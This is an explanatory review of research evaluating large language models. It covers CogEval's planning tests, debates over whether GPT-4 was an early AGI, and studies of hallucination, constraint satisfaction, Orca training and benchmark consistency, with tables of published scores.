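In one of the "Sparks" tests, GPT-4 explored a set of rooms through text and then drew a map of them. Momennejad, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Cognitive Maps and Planning in Large Language Models with CogEval*, asked whether that kind of success could be repeated in a proper experiment. A cognitive map is an internal representation of how places, people or things are connected. The idea comes from Edward Tolman's experiments, in which rodents explored a maze with no reward and later, when food appeared, quickly found the shortest route to it.

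CogEval is a protocol rather than a benchmark. Researchers define the ability they want to measure, choose tasks known to depend on it, vary and repeat those tasks many times, and add control conditions. To test planning, the CogEval team adapted experiments that psychologists had run on people using pictures or videos, never text, so the text versions were unlikely to be in any training data. As a further check, the team pointed GPT-4 to a figure in one of the original papers and asked it to draw the map, and it could not.

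The simplest environment has two routes:

```
lobby → room 1 → room 3 → room 5 ($10)
lobby → room 2 → room 4 → room 6 ($50)
```

The prompt describes both walks and asks which room to choose from the lobby to make the most money. The answer is room 2, which a model can find by comparing two sentences. The prompt then adds that the door from room 3 now leads to room 6, and the door from room 4 to room 5. This changes the answer to room 1, although the new information doesn't mention the lobby. A model that had only stored "room 2 leads to 50 dollars" would get this wrong. Other versions change the money in a chest, open a shortcut or block a door.

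The authors used six such graphs. Three of them consisted of dense clusters of places with few links between clusters. They also replaced the rooms with people or objects, and ran the tests on a range of models that included GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Google's Bard, Anthropic's Claude 1 and smaller open models. They put each prompt to the OpenAI models 30 times at each of three temperatures (a setting for how random the output is), and to the others once. These are average scores, where 1 is perfect:

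| Task | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Claude 1 | LLaMA-13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path of one step | 0.99 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.23 |
| Path of two steps | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.22 |
| Path of three steps | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.04 |
| Path of *n* steps | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.06 |
| Reward changed | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.28 |
| Connections changed | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.22 |

GPT-4 was the best of these four throughout, but its scores fell steeply as paths grew longer. In the statistical analysis, the shape of the graph accounted for more of the variation than the choice of model, and temperature made no significant difference.

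The clustered graphs were the hardest. Asked for the shortest path to a place one cluster away, GPT-4 failed all 30 times at temperature 0 and succeeded at most 10% of the time at higher temperatures. It invented connections, took long detours or went round in loops. Yet models could correctly list which pairs of places were connected. Models often did worse on a graph of 15 places than on one of 16 with better links between its clusters, so size alone doesn't explain the failures. GPT-4 did better within clusters when told to use breadth-first search, which checks every place one step away, then every place two steps away, and so on. The instruction hardly helped between clusters.

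Momennejad and colleagues conclude that the models have no planning ability "out of the box", possibly because they form no cognitive map. They suggest that the successes came from routes already spelled out in the prompt. The evidence that GPT-4 planned unreliably is strong, but a score of 0.60 on changed connections is too high to justify "no ability". The study also has no human scores on the written versions, so it doesn't show how much better a person would do after one reading.

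The result confirms the weakness that "Sparks" stressed most, but it also undermines the paper's way of collecting evidence, because a correct map of a few rooms is a poor guide to how GPT-4 handles a more tangled layout. CogEval also shows that researchers could avoid contaminated benchmarks and still score answers systematically, so the risk of contamination doesn't justify the less systematic approach in "Sparks".

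The explanation that the models lacked cognitive maps has held up less well. In *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026) examined the internal states of 11 newer open models. They gave a model two facts, such as that Alice has a daughter Beth and Beth has a daughter Carol, and then replaced the internal state for "Beth" with the one for "Eve" from a prompt about another family. The model then answered as if Eve were Alice's daughter and Carol's mother. It had kept the position in the family separate from the name, much like the roles and fillers that Palangi and Smolensky once built into a network by hand. But the models stored relationships mainly as pairs and combined them only when a question required it. That fits CogEval's finding that models knew the pairs but made mistakes on longer routes. Each prompt included only three people, so the experiment can't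 show whether newer models could handle the clustered graphs.

### Was GPT-4 an early AGI?

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) tried to supply the threshold that "Sparks" lacked. They define AGI as AI that matches the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They divide this into ten abilities, based on a standard psychological theory of human cognition, each worth up to 10%. GPT-4 scores 27%, and GPT-5, released in 2025, scores 57%. GPT-4 gets 8% for general knowledge but 0% in four areas, including reasoning about unfamiliar problems and storing long-term memories. GPT-5 gets 0% only for storing long-term memories. Bubeck had named memory as one of GPT-4's gaps in 2023, when he said it had AGI only in a "lowercase" sense.

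The percentages look more exact than they are. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of AGI definitions, credits this one with a precise reference group and well-tested theory, but notes that its creators still had to choose how to adapt the tests to machines and how to weight them. Hanna and Bender dismissed the paper proposing this definition on their podcast as a "paper shaped object", the same phrase they use for "Sparks". In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, including Ringer, want researchers to replace AGI with specific goals. By contrast, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig wrote in 2023 that current models had already achieved the most important parts of AGI, and linked to "Sparks" in support.

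"Sparks of AGI" described GPT-4 as an "early (yet still incomplete)" AGI, a claim no test could refute because it sets no minimum level of ability. GPT-4 did not meet the more demanding definition the paper started from. It couldn't plan reliably, and it kept nothing it had learned from one session to the next. Its range of abilities was new and real, but the paper's evidence supports little more than the claim that GPT-4 was more general than earlier models.

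### Where the technology was heading

"Sparks" has done much better as a forecast. Marcus wrote in 2023 that GPT-4 had little to do with AGI and that its strengths and weaknesses were qualitatively the same as before. Bubeck said in the Microsoft Research interview that the clearest thing GPT-4 had not done was discover new knowledge, and that he found it plausible a later system would. He imagined a future model using Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. He asked what it would mean if no human could follow the proof.

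In November 2026 this happened almost as he had described, though with a different company's model. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the hypothesis together with Claude and released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that independent mathematicians confirmed it with several proof-checkers within a day. No human-readable version exists. Alpöge's attempt at one passed 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (quoted in Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*).

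Models have also become much better at unfamiliar tasks, the kind "Sparks" tried to invent. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve without instructions. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, the leading models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one. Progress on paid work has been slower. On the Remote Labor Index, which gives AI agents real freelance projects, Anthropic reported in November that Claude Fable 5.2 matched or beat a human professional on 41.3% of them. That is a steep rise from the best agent's 2.5% a year earlier, but the model still falls short on most projects.

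"Sparks of AGI" suggested that further progress might need a new approach that goes beyond predicting the next word. Bubeck expected the change to come more in how models generate text than in how they learn from it. He was roughly right, since later models write out long working before they answer. This lets them try a step, find that it fails and go back, which GPT-4 could not do when calculating 3 × 7 + 21 × 27.

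## Where did his other studies find language models failing, and what helped?

Palangi's other studies of model failures mostly use narrower tasks than "Sparks", with answers that a program or a second model can check. The models invented facts, ignored conditions in the question and put objects in the wrong place. Several remedies helped, but the gains varied a lot between models and tasks.

### Listing an author's books

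*KITAB* (Abdin, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on about 13,000 queries about books by 611 authors. Each query set constraints, or conditions the answer must meet. For example, a request for all the books by Toni Morrison first published between 1970 and 1980 has two constraints, the author and the period. Palangi did not co-write *KITAB*, but it builds on a study he co-wrote, and he later helped re-run it on newer models.

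Suppose the right answer is *The Bluest Eye*, *Sula* and *Song of Solomon*, and a model lists *Sula*, *Song of Solomon*, *Beloved* and *The Color Purple*. Two of its four titles meet both constraints (50%). *Beloved* (1987) is by Morrison but from the wrong period (25%), and *The Color Purple* is irrelevant (25%) because Alice Walker wrote it. An invented title would also count as irrelevant, because the researchers could not check titles against every book ever published. The model found two of the three right books, so its completeness is 67%. An answer is fully correct only if it has every right book and no wrong ones.

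GPT-4 scored as follows, in per cent, on queries with one constraint besides the author:

| Measure | Period queries, from memory | Period queries, book list supplied | All queries, from memory | All queries, book list supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titles that meet the constraints | 46 | 90 | 51 | 78 |
| Right author, other constraint broken | 33 | 10 | 24 | 21 |
| Irrelevant or invented titles | 21 | 0 | 26 | 0 |
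| Completeness | 31 | 88 | 24 | 70 |
| Fully correct answers | 11 | 53 | 8 | 31 |

Giving GPT-4 a complete list of the author's books, as an ideal search tool would, stopped it from inventing titles, but it still picked some of the wrong ones. Among the books it returned that really were by the author, the share from the wrong period fell from about 42% to 10% with the list. Abdin and colleagues' conclusion that the list "is not helpful for satisfying constraints" is therefore too strong. It does hold for queries about the last letter of a title, where about 70% of the author's real books that GPT-4 returned broke the constraint with or without the list.

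Asking GPT-4 to list the author's books first and then filter them gave worse results. About 42% of the titles it first listed were irrelevant, and many of them stayed in the final answer. It also invented more titles for obscure authors, although the rate fell quickly as authors became slightly better known and then levelled off.

In 2024, Balachandran and colleagues repeated the test on nine models. Models had improved faster at filtering a supplied list than at recalling titles from memory. From memory, at most about 55% of any model's titles met the constraints, and at least a fifth were irrelevant. With the list supplied, Llama 3.1 405B reached 89%, compared with 75% for a late-2023 version of GPT-4.

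### Predicting errors from attention

As a language model writes each word, it gives every earlier word a weight, called attention, that determines how much that word contributes to the next one. Palangi co-authored *Attention Satisfies* (Yuksekgonul, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2023), the study behind KITAB's approach. It tested whether low attention to the words that state a constraint is a sign of a wrong answer, using three sizes of Llama 2, whose internal numbers are open to researchers.

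In a book query, the constraint words are the author's name and the years. The largest Llama 2 has 80 layers with 64 attention heads each, and every head computes its own weights, which gives 5,120 numbers per constraint. The team's method, SAT Probe, combines them:

probability that the constraint is met = σ(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b).

The a's are the attention weights, and the researchers fit the w's and b to answers they have already marked right or wrong. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. For a query with two constraints, the method multiplies their probabilities. If these are 0.8 for the author and 0.3 for the period, the answer gets 0.24, and the user can see that the period is more likely to be wrong.

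On book queries with the largest model, SAT Probe had an AUC of 0.84, where guessing would give 0.5. The model's confidence, meaning the probability it gave its answer, scored 0.76, and the two combined scored 0.86. For basketball players' birth years, confidence scored 0.91 and SAT Probe 0.81. Over all ten datasets, the two methods were about equally good, and combining them usually worked best.

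Even when SAT Probe has a good AUC, the answers it rates highest can still be mostly wrong. The largest model got only 17% of the book queries right. Of the fifth of its answers that SAT Probe rated highest, 55% were wrong, compared with 99% of the lowest-rated fifth. The method is therefore better at finding answers to discard than answers to trust. With the two smaller models, it could often detect a failure halfway through the computation, and stopping there would save about half the time spent on failed answers.

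SAT Probe also needs someone to mark the constraint words in advance, and the study doesn't establish that attention causes right answers. Attention was higher for famous names, so high attention may simply reflect how much a model has learned about someone.

### Learning from a list of names

Models also hallucinate, or invent things, when the facts are in the prompt, for example when they summarise a meeting. It is hard to train them not to, because checking a summary takes time. Jones, Palangi and colleagues (2023), in *Teaching Language Models to Hallucinate Less with Synthetic Tasks*, therefore trained models on an artificial task that a simple program can check. The prompt contains a list of random names and asks, for example, for the first five that start with E. Any name in the answer that isn't on the list is a hallucination. The two models tested, Orca and Vicuna, gave the exact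 answer less than 1% of the time.

The researchers left the models' own parameters alone and changed only the system message, the standing instruction that comes before a user's prompt. They added a series of numbers to the end of the message and adjusted those numbers to reduce

0.5 × error on the names task + 0.5 × change in the answers to ordinary questions.

The second half is meant to stop the model from learning quirks of the names task. For instance, a correct list of names has no line breaks, so a model trained only on names might learn to avoid them. It could then write "The items are:" and stop.

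Jones and colleagues tried the new system message on three realistic tasks. The table gives the percentage of outputs that GPT-4 judged to contain at least one unsupported detail.

| Task | Orca before | Orca after | Vicuna before | Vicuna after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering web searches from retrieved pages | 12.2 | 10.5 | 26.2 | 24.6 |
| Summarising meetings | 18.1 | 15.8 | 31.4 | 33.3 |
| Writing clinical reports | 47.0 | 28.6 | 50.2 | 42.3 |
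| Average | 25.8 | 18.3 | 35.9 | 33.4 |

Most of Orca's gain came from clinical reports, and Vicuna got slightly worse at meetings. Training only the system message mattered for Orca, whose average rose to 31.5% when the researchers trained all of its parameters on the same data.

A model could also lower its rate by saying less. To check for this, the researchers used separate software to count the medical terms in the clinical reports. In Orca's reports, the number of terms that did not appear in the doctor's conversation with the patient fell by 19%, while the number that did appear fell by only 1%. The improvement on clinical reports therefore seems real, but there is little evidence of a general solution.

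### Orca: learning from explanations

Orca was itself an attempt to improve a small model. Developers often trained small models on the answers of larger ones, but a short answer doesn't show how the larger model reached it. Orca's developers added instructions such as "think step-by-step" to a wide range of questions and collected the step-by-step answers, which they called explanation traces. They trained a 13-billion-parameter Llama model on about 5 million answers from ChatGPT and 1 million from GPT-4.

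In *Orca 2*, Mitra, Del Corro and colleagues (2023) argued that a small model shouldn't always copy a large model's approach. GPT-4 may be able to directly answer a question that a small model has to work through in steps. They sorted the training tasks into types, chose a strategy for each and wrote detailed instructions that made the larger model follow it.

One task was to put five shuffled sentences about a traffic policeman in the right order. GPT-4 got this wrong when asked directly, but succeeded when told to identify the theme, look for causes and effects, find the opening sentence and then arrange the rest. The researchers trained Orca 2 on the puzzle and the successful answer, but replaced the detailed instructions with a general one about being a careful assistant, a technique they call prompt erasing. Without those instructions, the small model has to learn to recognise from the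 puzzle which strategy to use.

The table compares models on four benchmarks. Scores are percentages, except for MT-Bench, where GPT-4 rates conversations out of 10.

| Benchmark | Orca 2 (13B) | Orca 1 (13B) | Llama 2 Chat (13B) | Llama 2 Chat (70B) | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (maths word problems) | 59.1 | 26.5 | 25.1 | 52.0 | 85.5 |
| CRASS ("what if" questions) | 86.9 | 90.2 | 61.3 | 74.8 | 94.5 |
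| MMLU (57 subjects) | 57.7 | 53.8 | 49.1 | 58.5 | 80.6 |
| MT-Bench (conversation) | 6.15 | 5.92 | 6.64 | 6.82 | 9.04 |

A well-known objection to this kind of training is that it copies style more than ability. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) found that imitation made small models sound like ChatGPT and follow instructions better, but did much less for their factual accuracy, coding and problem-solving, a difference human raters had trouble noticing.

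Orca 2's results don't fit that pattern. It beat the Llama 2 chat model of the same size on questions with definite answers and lost to it on conversation, where style should help most. But some of the gains are less impressive than they look. Orca 2 was trained on GSM8K's training problems. Its added training data did not include CRASS or MMLU, but the first Orca scored slightly higher on CRASS, so the new strategies can't explain Orca 2's high score there. On MMLU, the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 scores 54.8% in published results when the prompt includes sample questions, which cuts Orca 2's lead to about three points.

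Mitra and colleagues say that such training does not necessarily teach a model new facts. The objection therefore holds for knowledge but understates what the training can do for reasoning. However, when instructed to be careful, Orca 2 put more unsupported statements in its summaries, because it sometimes drew conclusions that went beyond the source. At Google, Palangi has continued this line of work with Plan-Tuning, which trains small models on the way larger ones break a problem into subtasks. Google Research reports an average gain of about 7% on two maths benchmarks.

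Having a model solve the same problem by several different methods and then combining the answers can also help, and it requires no training. In *Diversity of Thought Improves Reasoning Abilities of LLMs* (2023), another paper Palangi co-wrote, this raised accuracy by 29.6 percentage points on one version of Blocksworld, a puzzle about rearranging stacks of blocks.

### Why one score is not enough

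An image generator asked for a dog to the left of a bench can leave out the bench or put the dog on the wrong side. VISOR, a benchmark Palangi helped to create, scores these failures separately. According to *InfSplign* (2025), it has 25,280 prompts about the positions of two objects and uses an object detector to check four images for each prompt. If 40 of 100 images contain both objects and 20 of those place them correctly, the overall score is 20% and the score for placement alone is 50%. In *Controllable Text-to-Image Generation with GPT-4* (2023), Stable Diffusion scored 18.8% overall and DALL-E 2 scored 37.9%. Newer generators do much better on simple prompts but still do poorly on complicated scenes. On a harder benchmark in *SpatialReward* (2026), which also tests depth and the direction objects face, Alibaba's Qwen-Image averages 0.23 out of 1.

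VISOR, KITAB and CogEval all divide a task into parts that can be checked separately, change one condition at a time and report each result, so a reader can see whether a model lacked the facts or misused them. The weak point of this approach is that the checker can be wrong. An object detector can miss a bench, and a language model can misgrade another model's answers.

Eureka, the 2024 evaluation by Balachandran and colleagues, applied this approach to 12 leading models. They left out most benchmarks that the models had nearly mastered and broke down the results by subgroup and condition, which revealed gaps that an average would hide. GPT-4o, for example, answered 96% of questions about a long text correctly when the two facts it needed came at the start, but only 77% when they were scattered through it.

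Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most accurate at judging depth in images and Gemini 1.5 Pro at judging height, while GPT-4o was best at locating objects. Most models did better when given a task as text than when given the same task as a picture.

The team also ran identical prompts three times with the randomness setting at zero. On a sample of questions about images, Gemini 1.5 Pro's answers differed between runs in 26% of cases. Its scores for whole subject areas changed by only 1 to 4 points, because answers that became right offset others that became wrong. Two Llama models and Mistral Large were almost perfectly consistent.

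Model updates caused a similar problem. If a new version fixes 15 answers out of 100 and breaks 10 others, its score rises by five points, but anyone who relied on those 10 is worse off. Balachandran and colleagues found several cases in the Claude, GPT and Llama families where an update broke the answers to more than 10% of the examples. For some types of question, updates broke more answers than they fixed.

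### Where models stand in 2026

The models in these studies are now several generations old. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times.

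Their main score is the chance that, when four of the six answers to each of the four variants are drawn at random, all of them are correct. This is a severe test. Suppose a model gets 23 of its 24 answers in a group right. For the variant with the mistake, only 5 of the 15 ways to draw four answers avoid it, so the model scores 33% for the group despite its 96% accuracy.

| Model | Right on a single try | All 16 answers right | All 16 right, vision | All 16 right, maths and symbols |
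|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 90.2% | 98.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 69.9% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 62.4% | 83.3% |

All three models beat the 90.8% that individual people scored on the original version of each question. Consistency is still a problem for most models, but these figures exaggerate how often they make mistakes in ordinary use, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. The researchers also didn't test how consistently a person would answer the same question 16 times.

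Image understanding remains the main weakness. Visual errors made up 73% of the wrong answers, and most often the model misjudged a position or direction or miscounted objects. More reasoning hardly helped with vision. When Gemini 4 Carbon moved from low to high effort, its consistency score rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on maths and symbols, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision.

*Humanity's First Exam* suggests that the filtering half of KITAB's task has become much easier, since the exam's maths and symbols group includes sorting lists and following strict rules about wording. It has no questions like KITAB's, so it can't show how often current models invent a book. Recall from memory is a separate ability from filtering, and a new run of KITAB, without web search and with plenty of little-known authors, would test it directly.
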